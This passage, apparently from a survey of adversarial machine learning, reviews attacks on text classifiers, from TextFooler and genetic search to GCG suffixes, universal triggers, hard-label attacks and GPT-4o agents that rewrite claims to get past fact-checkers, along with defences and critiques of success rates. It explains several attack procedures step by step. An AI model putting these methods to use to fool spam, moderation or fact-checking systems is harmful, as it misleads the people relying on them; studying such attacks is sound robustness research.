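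The guarantee doesn't cover larger patches, several patches at once, or small changes across the whole image. It also doesn't cover appearing attacks or wrong class labels, for which Xiang and Mittal suggest an additional classifier. An alert counts as a successful defense under the guarantee, but triggering one might be enough for an attacker who only wants a car to stop or hand control back to its driver.

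ObjectSeeker, a later defence, masks out parts of the image so that at least one masked version is free of the patch. It works without prior knowledge of the patch's shape, size or position. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it raised certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier work while reducing clean performance by about 1%. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guarantees that rely on alerts to inputs that earlier methods could not certify, including some that the model already misclassifies without a patch.

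## Experiments on text classifiers whose scores or gradients are visible

The best-known experiments on text classifiers date from 2018 to 2022. In most of them the attacker could see the model's output probabilities, and in some also its gradients. The targets were the standard classifiers of the time: convolutional networks, LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word) and BERT. The reported success rates apply to those models, but researchers still build attacks in much the same way.

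### Four choices that define a text attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), who introduced the TextAttack library, describe a text attack as four choices:

- The goal is the error the attacker wants, such as any wrong label or one particular label.
- The transformation is the kind of edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters.
- The constraints reject edits that change the text too much, for example by altering a word's part of speech.
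- The search method determines which edits the attacker tries, and in what order.

The transformation and constraints together define the perturbation set S(x), and the goal determines the quantity A(x′) that the attacker maximizes. Morris and colleagues sorted 16 published attacks this way. Eight of them used the same search method, which ranks the words by importance and greedily replaces them in that order. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same four components.

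Looser constraints can therefore raise the ASR even if the search is no better.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) presented TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* as a simple baseline, and many later papers compare their attacks with it. It is a score-based attack that succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Morris and colleagues give the example "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier labelled positive with 99% confidence. The final swap below is the one TextFooler found, but the intermediate numbers and the other candidate words are made up for illustration.

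1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. Suppose it falls from 0.99 to 0.70 without "perfect", to 0.96 without "performance" and to 0.98 without "actor". "Perfect" then comes first, with a score of 0.29. TextFooler drops function words such as "by" and "the" from the list.
2. **Find close words.** It looks up "perfect" in a table of word vectors that places synonyms near each other, and takes up to 50 words with a cosine similarity above 0.7. These might include "flawless", "spotless", "ideal" and "perfection".
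3. **Check the part of speech.** "Perfection" is a noun, so it drops out.
4. **Check the sentence.** TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the sentence. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and TextFooler discards the candidate if the vectors are not similar enough.
5. **Substitute.** It runs the classifier on each surviving version. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

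Here the attack ends after one swap, because the classifier labelled "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. With the numbers above, the attack would take nine queries: one for the original sentence, five for the deletions and three for the candidates. If TextFooler reaches the end of the list without flipping the label, the attack fails.

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which ranks the word higher.

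Jin and colleagues define a valid adversarial example by its similarity to the original text, but the sentence check in their pseudocode compares each new version with the previous altered one. The check could therefore let small shifts in meaning add up over a dozen word swaps.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test examples from each dataset. These are their results for BERT, with the ASR calculated from the two accuracies:

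| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (four news topics) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake (real or fake news articles) | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

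TextFooler made BERT misclassify 85% of the IMDB reviews it had originally classified correctly. The attack's success rate on AG's News was about the same, but it had to change a much larger share of each text. It changed about nine of the 43 words in an average news item, compared with about 13 of the 215 in an average IMDB review, so a reader would have much more reason to notice the changes in the news item.

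BERT was slightly more robust than the older models. On IMDB, TextFooler cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to zero by changing 3.5% of the words.

Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake-news classifier label a real article fake, and much harder to make it label a fake article real. Someone spreading false stories needs the second kind of error, so the overall ASR of 80% probably overstates the danger from that attacker.

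The sentence check weakened the attack but produced better substitutes. BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 11.5% with the check and to 6.2% without it. In a sentence about animated faces that are "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off.

### Other kinds of edit

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its substitutes from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of synonyms. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) also let it replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another. For each word, PWWS first finds the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability most. It then orders the words by

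softmax(saliency) × (fall in probability from the best synonym),

where saliency is the fall in probability when an "unknown" token replaces the word. Suppose word A has a saliency of 0.6 but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.2, while word B has a saliency of 0.1 and a synonym that lowers it by 0.4. The softmax gives A a weight 1.65 times as large as B's (e⁰·⁵), so their scores stand at 0.33 to 0.40, and PWWS replaces B first. TextFooler's kind of ranking would probably start with A, even though A has no good substitute.

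On IMDB, PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing 3.81% of the words. On AG's News, accuracy fell only from 90.56% to 56.72%, even though the attack replaced 16.76% of the words. TextFooler's table shows the same pattern, with long film reviews needing less editing than news topics.

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses an ordinary BERT, trained to predict missing words, to find substitute words for attacks on copies of BERT trained as classifiers. The attack ranks words by replacing each one with a mask token. To find substitutes, it gives BERT the whole sentence with nothing masked and takes the most probable words at each position. Li and colleagues illustrate the reason with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" were masked, BERT could just as well predict "dog", but with "cat" visible its predictions stay closer to the original meaning.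 They can still include antonyms, which the attack removes with a separate dictionary when the target is a sentiment classifier.

These substitutes fit their context better than entries from a fixed table, and the attack needed fewer of them. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, and used 454 queries per review compared with TextFooler's 1,134. On AG's News, it changed 15.4% of the words and used 213 queries.

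Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) later ran all three attacks on the same BERT classifiers, with five samples of 1,000 texts per dataset, and found a different order. On IMDB, accuracy fell to 0.8% under TextFooler, 1.7% under PWWS and 3.3% under BERT-Attack. The earlier experiment on BERT had reported 13.6% under TextFooler, and this difference between experiments is far larger than the gap between TextFooler and BERT-Attack in either one. Small differences between published results are therefore weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another, unless the same researchers ran both with the same settings.

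Zhao and colleagues also give examples of poor word substitutions that passed the automatic checks. In a film review with the phrase "in front of", TextFooler replaced "front" with "newsweek" and BERT-Attack replaced it with "after". PWWS changed "behind the camera" to "bum the camera".

DeepWordBug (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) misspells important words instead of replacing them with synonyms. It swaps two letters or replaces, deletes or inserts one, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". A word-level classifier has no entry for "Texm" and treats it as an unknown word, so one wrong letter removes all the information the classifier would get from the word, though a person can still read it.

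The attack can score words without deleting them one at a time. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", one of its rules scores "favorite" by the difference between the classifier's output on "favorite restaurant" and its output on "restaurant" alone.

Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30 single-letter edits per text. On the Enron spam dataset, where emails average 190 words, these edits cut an LSTM's accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words cut it only to 67.8%. The same limit is very loose for AG's News, where items average only 41 words. Across eight datasets, the best rule for choosing which words to misspell made the LSTM lose an average of 68% of its original accuracy. A character-level network, which has no unknown words, still lost 48%.

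Ren and colleagues point out that a spellchecker in front of the classifier can remove many adversarial misspellings. Synonym attacks are harder to undo because every word in the altered text is a real one.

### How much the search method matters

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of altered texts instead of a single one. It starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one word replaced. To choose a replacement, it takes the eight nearest words in a synonym table, keeps the four that a language model rates most plausible in context, and picks the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. If no version fools the classifier, the algorithm keeps the best one and creates the rest of the next generation by combining pairs of versions. For each word in a new version, it chooses at random which of the two parents to copy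 from, and it then makes one more replacement. Versions that give the wrong label a higher probability are more likely to become parents. The search runs for at most 20 generations.

The genetic attack can in principle find word swaps that work only in combination, which a greedy search may miss. It targeted an LSTM and could change at most 20% of a review's words. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the same replacement step without a population succeeded on only 52%.

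That result favors genetic search, but the baseline was weak because it chose the word to change at random. The attack also did much worse in Li and colleagues' comparison on BERT, where it used 6,493 queries per review and still left accuracy on IMDB at 45.7%. However, that test covered only 50 reviews.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner comparison in *Searching for a Search Method*. They held the permitted edits fixed and changed only the search, then repeated the comparison with three sets of edits. One set took substitutes from word vectors, another from WordNet, and a third from HowNet, a dictionary that groups words by basic units of meaning. Each set also had its own similarity checks. The table gives the ASR against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets:

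| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Best single swap at every step | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Beam search keeping eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
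| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

(Particle swarm is another population method, in which each text borrows words from the best versions found so far.)

The choice of permitted edits affected the attack success rate (ASR) much more than the search method did. With word vectors, replacing TextFooler's ranking with a particle swarm raised the ASR by 13.5 percentage points and took 107 times as many queries. Keeping the ranking but replacing word vectors with HowNet raised the ASR by 58 points. In all three columns, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse than taking the best single swap at every step.

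The result in the random-order row is surprising because Jin and colleagues had found their word ranking crucial. When they replaced random words instead of highly ranked ones, BERT's accuracy on AG's News fell only to 80.8%, compared with 12.5% for the full attack. But they held the share of changed words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it had tried every word. Ranking therefore seems to matter most when the attacker can change only a few words. Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On IMDB, attacking words in reading order cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 10.00%, not far from the 5.50% under PWWS, but changed 15.06% of the words, compared with 3.81% for PWWS.

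An attacker can also start with a fast search and refine the result. TAMPERS, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, first uses a greedy search to find a text that fools the classifier. It then restores the original words one at a time, starting with the least important, and after each restoration runs a small genetic search over the words that are still changed. On IMDB, it altered only 2.3% of the words and reduced BERT's accuracy to 0.3%. It took 98 seconds per review, compared with 2,477 for the original genetic attack.

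### Using the gradient

With access to gradients, an attacker can rank all the words in a single backward pass instead of deleting them one by one. In Yoo and colleagues' test with word vectors, gradient ranking cut the average number of queries from 189 to 55 and barely changed the ASR (from 33.7% to 33.2%). With HowNet, however, the ASR fell from 91.9% to 77.6%. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) uses gradient ranking in the A2T attack, which has to be fast because it generates new examples while a model trains. During training, A2T stops after 200 queries per text.

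*SemAttack*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), also uses the gradient to choose the substitutes. It adds a small change to each token's vector and adjusts that change by gradient steps, much as an image attack adjusts pixels. After each step, it replaces the token with the permitted token whose vector is closest to the changed one. Limiting the choice to permitted tokens avoids unrelated words. These tokens can be typos, WordNet synonyms or words that BERT associates with similar contexts. For "experienced", the last group contains "encountered" when the word is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective. Changing "experienced sales rep" to "skilled sales rep" moved one Yelp review from the most negative of five ratings to the most positive.

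Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 97.6% for SemAttack against BERT, compared with 71.5% for the word-level version of HotFlip. SemAttack lowered BERT's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4%. Since 97.6% and 2.4% add to 100%, the success rate appears to include reviews that BERT had already misclassified. Counting only reviews that BERT originally got right, the rates would be about 97% for SemAttack and 60% for HotFlip. With typos alone, SemAttack's rate was 42.4%, so the choice of edits again accounted for much of its success.

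All of these attacks start over with each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead searched for universal triggers, short phrases that cause errors when added to almost any input. The search starts by putting a filler such as "the the the" in front of each review in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch, uses HotFlip's estimate to find better tokens for each position, and repeats with new batches. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a trivial solution.

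The search produced the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. Another phrase, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

A trigger resembles an adversarial patch, since both are confined to one part of the input and are found by averaging over many examples (texts for a trigger, scenes for a patch). Once someone has found a working trigger, others can use it without any access to the model or any computation. However, the phrase looks odd. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect such ungrammatical phrases, and tries to generate natural-sounding ones instead.

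A trigger can also change what a text means. Wallace and colleagues attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding "nobody" to the front of it made one model label 99.43% of them as contradictions. They argue that the models had learned shortcuts from the dataset, in which some words often appear with particular labels. But adding "nobody" may well make the second sentence contradict the first, so some of these answers could be right.

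### Newer and larger classifiers

Some recent attacks still use the older methods. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) attacks misinformation detectors by reading the output probabilities, ranking words and searching for replacements. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) applies a genetic attack to BERT and a convolutional network. One of its swaps on AG's News changes "Congress" to "Senate", which keeps the story's topic but alters a fact. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) departs further from the older methods by using a large language model to write the adversarial text, and the attack's success depends heavily on how capable that model is.

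Direct repeats of the old tests on newer models are scarce, and some are weak. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) report that TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of texts against BERT and on none against Flan-T5, a newer model that generates text. But their BERT classified only 48 of 100 short film reviews correctly, no better than guessing between two labels, whereas Zhao and colleagues' BERT scored about 94% on the same dataset. Gidatkar and colleagues also report that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, but they made only seven attempts. An attack that works 35% of the time would fail all seven about one time in 20.

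Much better evidence comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). They built classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. In each round it uses the gradient to shortlist single-token changes, tests them on the model and keeps the best. They ran GCG separately on each text, which makes it stronger than a universal trigger. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

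On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. Larger models were not reliably more robust on other tasks. On spam detection, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made Pythia easier to attack. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam. A company that replaces its spam filter with a much larger model therefore can't assume the new one will be harder to fool, even if it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary email.

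These rates aren't comparable with TextFooler's, because GCG leaves the original text intact and may add any ten tokens, including gibberish, while TextFooler has to replace words with synonyms. Howe and colleagues checked a sample of attacked texts by hand to confirm that the correct label hadn't changed. They also tested an attack called BEAST, which builds its ending from tokens that a small language model considers likely. On a random sample, its texts got past a filter designed to catch improbable wording.

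Training on adversarial examples can make text classifiers more robust, but in early experiments the gains were small or absent, or came with lower accuracy on unaltered text. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to the training data and saw no improvement against new attacks. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on MR under the TextFooler attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues raised an LSTM's accuracy under attack from 2.2% to 29.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.3% to 61.9%.

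Howe and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each adversarial example, although each example also takes more computation. They then measured how quickly an attacker must increase computation to keep up with a defender who trains for longer. In their spam test, an attacker trying to hold the success rate at 2% could increase computation more slowly than the defender at every model size, but this advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues, a large enough model trained this way would take more computation to attack than to defend, but none of the models they tested reached that point.

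## Experiments on text classifiers that reveal only a label or nothing

An attacker who sees only the final label can't use probabilities to rank words, as TextFooler does. Changing the original text one word at a time then works poorly, because nearly every query returns the original label.

Hard-label attacks on text usually work backwards from a mistake. The attacker replaces words with random synonyms until the model errs, which often leaves the text badly mangled, and then restores original words as long as the mistake persists. Each query during this restoration shows whether the model still errs without a particular change.

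Hard-label attacks on image classifiers can also start from an input that the model gets wrong, but they have more room to move. Any blend of the starting image s and the original x,

(1 − t)·x + t·s, with t between 0 and 1,

is itself a valid image. The attacker can try t = 0.5, go on to 0.25 if the label is still wrong or to 0.75 if it is right, and keep halving the interval. Ten queries locate a point where the label changes to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. From there the attacker can creep along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, towards the original.

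Text has no halfway point between "prompt" and "expeditious", and restoring one word can make the change at another position indispensable.

### LBA: repairing the text with few queries

Older hard-label attacks repair the starting text in several ways. HLA uses a genetic algorithm. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack treat each replacement as a move between word vectors and estimate a gradient from the labels. HQA-Attack tests one intermediate synonym at each position to find a promising direction, so it doesn't have to try every synonym. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that all of these methods are essentially greedy because they choose the word at one position before moving to the next, so an unlucky early choice can rule out better combinations.

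LBA can return to a position it has already changed. It adapts Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a statistical method that moves at random among possibilities but spends more time on those with high scores:

1. Replace random words with random synonyms of the same part of speech until the label flips, then put some of the original words back.
2. Pick one of the changed positions at random and try another synonym there.
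3. Score the new text without querying the model, and accept or reject it at random, with better odds for a higher score.
4. Send an accepted text to the model. If the model gets it wrong, record the position and try to restore more original words.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queries run out.

The score is A × Q. Q measures quality as a weighted sum of the reduction in changed words (0.50), similarity in meaning (0.25), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10). The factor A partly makes up for the missing probabilities. It is a softmax over the number of times a change at each position has led to a mistake. If changes to "notch" have led to three mistakes and changes to "prompt" to one, "notch" gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of "prompt". In a test on film reviews, 28.8% of the texts that LBA accepted fooled the model, compared with 21.8% when the score used Q alone.

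Guo and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each of four datasets. They set three query budgets per dataset, based on the average number of queries TextFooler needs, and counted the queries spent on finding the starting text. These are the results against BERT for the smallest and largest budgets:

| Dataset | Queries allowed | ASR of every hard-label attack | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the best older hard-label attack | ASR of TextFooler |
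|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 13.7% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| AG's News | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 55.9% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% | 80.1% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40.3% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% | 75.0% |

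All the hard-label attacks have the same attack success rate because they find their starting text in the same way, and that text already counts as a success, however much it has been changed. LBA's advantage lies entirely in how it repairs the starting text, and it matters most when few queries are allowed. On AG's News, the share of words LBA changed was 11 percentage points lower than its best rival's with 100 queries, but only 2 points lower with 300. LBA also changed the fewest words of any hard-label attack on a convolutional network and an LSTM, at every query budget.

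TextFooler succeeded less often even though it used the classifier's probabilities. It must first rank the words, which uses about 20 of its 50 queries on a 20-word sentence, and it rejects synonyms that change the sentence too much. HLA's random start doesn't limit how much the text changes, and after 50 queries per review on MR, 31% of the words were still changed. The table therefore doesn't show that a label is more useful to an attacker than a probability.

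With the smallest budgets, the hard-label attacks also fooled language models prompted to classify text. The ASR against Llama 2 (the 7-billion-parameter chat version) was about 90% on MR and 63% on Yelp. Against a version of GPT-4o mini, it was about 72% on MR and 51% on Yelp. LBA changed more of the words to fool GPT-4o mini (20% on MR and 22% on Yelp) than to fool BERT (14% and 8%).

Some of the replacements are poor synonyms. In a restaurant review that praised the service as "top notch and prompt", LBA replaced "notch" with "buttocks" and "prompt" with "expeditious", and Llama 2 changed its label from positive to negative. Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label and rate the texts that BERT misclassified at the smallest budget. On MR, it gave LBA's texts the original label 66.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for unaltered reviews, and rated only 38.0% as fully understandable. GPT-4o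 may also have misclassified some of them, but ten volunteers who labelled a sample of LBA's MR texts made with 100 queries chose the original label only 70.4% of the time. The edits had probably made the sentiment unclear in a fair share of the texts counted as successful attacks.

### Attacking a local copy

Even fifty queries about one sentence may be too many to go unnoticed. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, point out that typical attacks send a website hundreds or thousands of texts that differ by a word or so, and argue that the site could easily recognize and block this pattern. In their view, the only practical approach is to develop the attack on a local copy of the classifier, or a close approximation, and submit only the finished text.

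They claim that such queries are easy to notice but don't test this, and an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. Still, the argument applies to LBA as much as to TextFooler, since even LBA's smallest budget allows 400 queries for one IMDB review.

With a local copy of the classifier, the attacker can again use scores and gradients. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, used this to adapt PGD to text. Their attack, T-PGD, runs the text through a BERT classifier trained by the attacker and repeatedly makes small changes to the token vectors in the direction that raises the loss. To turn the altered vectors back into text, it takes them from an intermediate layer and applies the component that BERT uses to predict missing words. Decoding at a later layer keeps the text closer to the original but fools the target less often, so Yuan and colleagues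 chose the layer separately for each dataset (layer 10 for film reviews and layer 7 for news).

HotFlip chooses a new word from a single gradient estimate, which may be unreliable for a large change. T-PGD instead accumulates small steps until the decoded text changes. If the new text doesn't fool the target, the search continues from the altered vectors rather than from those of the decoded words, so it keeps its progress. T-PGD queries the target only when it finds a new text that is closer in meaning to the original than earlier candidates, and it needs only the target's label to determine when to stop. Yuan and colleagues report that T-PGD succeeds more often and produces more fluent text than earlier attacks.

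Even an attacker with an exact copy of the target classifier may fail if the target's answers involve chance. Rusert and Srinivasan's defence, Sample Shielding, draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30% of its words, classifies every sample and takes a majority vote. Each altered word is missing from about 70 of the samples. In one test, the attacker had an exact copy of a BERT classifier but didn't know about the defence. TextFooler cut the copy's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 91.3% to 1.0%. With the defence, the classifier still labelled 74.4% of the altered reviews correctly, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 86.8%.

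Rusert and Srinivasan then also gave the attacker a local copy of the defence, with 30 samples per text to save time, and tested the attack on 100 reviews. TextFooler's ASR was 78% against the local shielded copy, but fell to 6% when the attacker submitted the resulting texts to the site, which drew fresh samples. TextFooler stops at the first wrong vote, so it often stops at a text that was misclassified only because of an unlucky draw. An adaptive attacker would keep editing until the text was misclassified on many draws, much as EOT averages over camera views. Rusert and Srinivasan didn't test such an attack, and the 6% probably understates what it could achieve.

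Attackers will often have only a rough approximation of the target. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used a RoBERTa classifier to prepare attacks, then tried them on four fact-checking systems, which look up evidence before they judge a claim true or false. TextFooler, DeepWordBug and two similar attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the three systems built on language models. The best of them succeeded on 26.6% of claims against ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords.

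Part of the reason is that the RoBERTa classifier classifies a claim by its wording alone, so a synonym that causes an error there needn't affect a search for evidence. The test was also unusually hard for the attacks, because Bethany and colleagues allowed each of them only 10 queries per claim, even on the local classifier, which an attacker can query almost freely. The claims averaged 103 characters, or roughly 17 words, so TextFooler would typically run out of queries before it had ranked all the words.

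### Language models that rewrite the whole text

Bethany and colleagues' own attack uses GPT-4o to rewrite the whole claim instead of changing it word by word. It needs no local copy of the fact-checking system, which returns only "true" or "false". If an attempt fails, a second GPT-4o agent uses the history of attempts to revise the instructions for the next one, for up to 10 attempts. Each rewrite must pass two automatic similarity checks, a GPT-4o check that the core assertion is unchanged, and a coherence check.

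They tested it on 500 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated:

| Fact-checking system | ASR with fixed instructions | ASR with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Verifact (Google search and GPT-4o mini) | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ICL (Google search and Qwen2-VL-72B) | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity (the Sonar model with web search) | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ClaimBuster (keyword matching) | 95.0% | 97.0% |

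Most of the success came from simply rewriting the claim, and less from learning from failures. ClaimBuster's figure is inflated because "not enough information" answers counted as mistakes.

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and their reading level rose from about eighth grade to college. They also contained more hedges, such as "reportedly" and "might", which can change whether a claim is true. For example, "The mayor reportedly took bribes" can be true even if "The mayor took bribes" is false. Annotators helped set the similarity thresholds, but nobody checked the successful rewrites by hand, so some verdicts counted as errors may be correct.

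Using GPT-4o to put each claim into plain language before checking it cut the attack success rate from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL and from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact. However, the attack had produced its rewrites without the simplifier in place, and an attacker who knew about it could search for rewrites that still fool the checker after simplification.

A language model can also serve as a zero-shot classifier, which labels a text by following an instruction, without training on labelled examples for the task. *From Insight to Exploit* attacked GPT-4o and Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) using 100 statements that PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire", its worst rating. In the more elaborate of its two attacks, a language model explains why the target called the statement false, turns the explanation into instructions, rewrites the statement, and scores the rewrite's similarity to the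 original from 1 to 10. This attack can use up to eight rounds of feedback.

The attack succeeded on 65.5% of the statements that GPT-4o had labelled correctly and 100% of those that Llama 3 had. The simpler attack gives one model fixed instructions and tells the model after each round whether its attempt succeeded. It did almost as well, at 63.1% and 100%, and cost 1.5 cents per text with GPT-4o instead of 7 cents. PromptAttack, an earlier method that asks a language model for typos, synonyms or unguided paraphrases, succeeded on 1.2% and 0%.

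In those tests the target and the attacker were the same model. When GPT-4o did the rewriting and Llama 3 was the target, the ASR fell from 100% to 60.9%. GPT-4o is unlikely to be a worse writer than Llama 3, but it judged similarity more strictly and had to give a score of at least 7, compared with 6 for Llama 3. Much of Llama 3's 100% ASR therefore probably came from lax similarity checks. The rewrites also transferred well to a smaller zero-shot classifier that had labelled all the original statements correctly. Of the successful rewrites, 72% of GPT-4o's and all of Llama 3's fooled it.

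In one published example of such a rewrite, the original statement held a congressman responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company, and the rewrite said that he had supported the guarantee. This weaker claim could be true even though the original is false. A person spreading the original falsehood might have little use for a statement that gets past the classifier because it no longer makes the same accusation. *From Insight to Exploit* also acknowledges that some rewrites inserted fictional scenarios and still received high similarity scores.

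### Classifiers whose labels can change

Most text attacks assume that the model picks one label from a fixed list. Some classifiers return several labels at once, and a language model may answer "happy" when the list offers only "joy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) handles both cases with an attack called TDOA, which replaces the changing labels with a few broad groups.

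In TDOA, the attacker uses the target classifier to label 50 texts. A public language model turns each text and its labels into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts the 50 results into three groups, which may roughly correspond to positive, negative and neutral. The attacker then trains a small local classifier to predict the group. To attack a text, TDOA finds the group furthest from it in meaning, ranks the words by how much deleting each one raises that group's probability, and replaces words with synonyms that raise it further. It stops when the local classifier's prediction changes or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

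Aiming for the most distant group makes an attack more likely to transfer, because the target may still correctly classify a text that only just crosses the local classifier's boundary.

With several labels per text, success is a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues measure the average share of the original labels that disappear:

1 − (number of original labels that remain) / (number of original labels).

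If a text's labels change from joy, surprise and love to love and anger, only one of the three original labels remains, so the attack scores two thirds. If the model keeps all three and adds anger, the attack scores zero, although the extra label would be a serious error for some purposes.

On Emotion, a dataset of Twitter messages, TDOA removed 42% to 53% of the labels that three multi-label classifiers had assigned, using one query per text. The best of the older hard-label attacks removed 25% to 28% and needed about 10 to 14 queries. Wang and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on Emotion and on SST5, a set of film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. CE Attack, the strongest competing attack, prompts the language model to state its confidence and uses that in place of the hidden probability.

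| Attack | GPT-4o, Emotion | GPT-4o, SST5 | GPT-4.1, Emotion | GPT-4.1, SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA, one submission | 40.8% | 32.0% | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, best of five submissions | 63.7% | 56.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| CE Attack, 12 to 17 queries | 58.0% | 55.6% | 60.3% | 66.8% |

The count of one submission leaves out the 50 queries used to train the local classifier. They add little per text when an attacker submits thousands of texts, but someone who wants to get a single post past a filter would need 51 queries, about as many as LBA's smallest budget. The training queries are different texts, though, so they would look less suspicious than 50 versions of the same one.

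The definition of success for the language models is also generous. Any change of label counts, including a change from "positive" to "very positive" on SST5, or from "joy" to "happy" on a tweet if the model gives a label that isn't on the list. Harmless rewording could cause some of these changes too, so the ASR would be more informative if reported with the rate at which ordinary paraphrases change the label. When GPT-4o paraphrased the altered texts before classification, TDOA's ASR against GPT-4.1 fell from 50.3% to 36.0% on Emotion, but only from 50.8% to 44.3% on SST5, where neighbouring grades are easy to confuse.

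## Studies asking people to judge adversarial text

Limiting changes to a small ε does not guarantee that an altered text keeps its correct label. Readers can see every change, apart from tricks such as invisible characters, and changing a word may change the label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe a film review in which TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counts towards TextFooler's attack success rate even though many readers would now agree with BERT.

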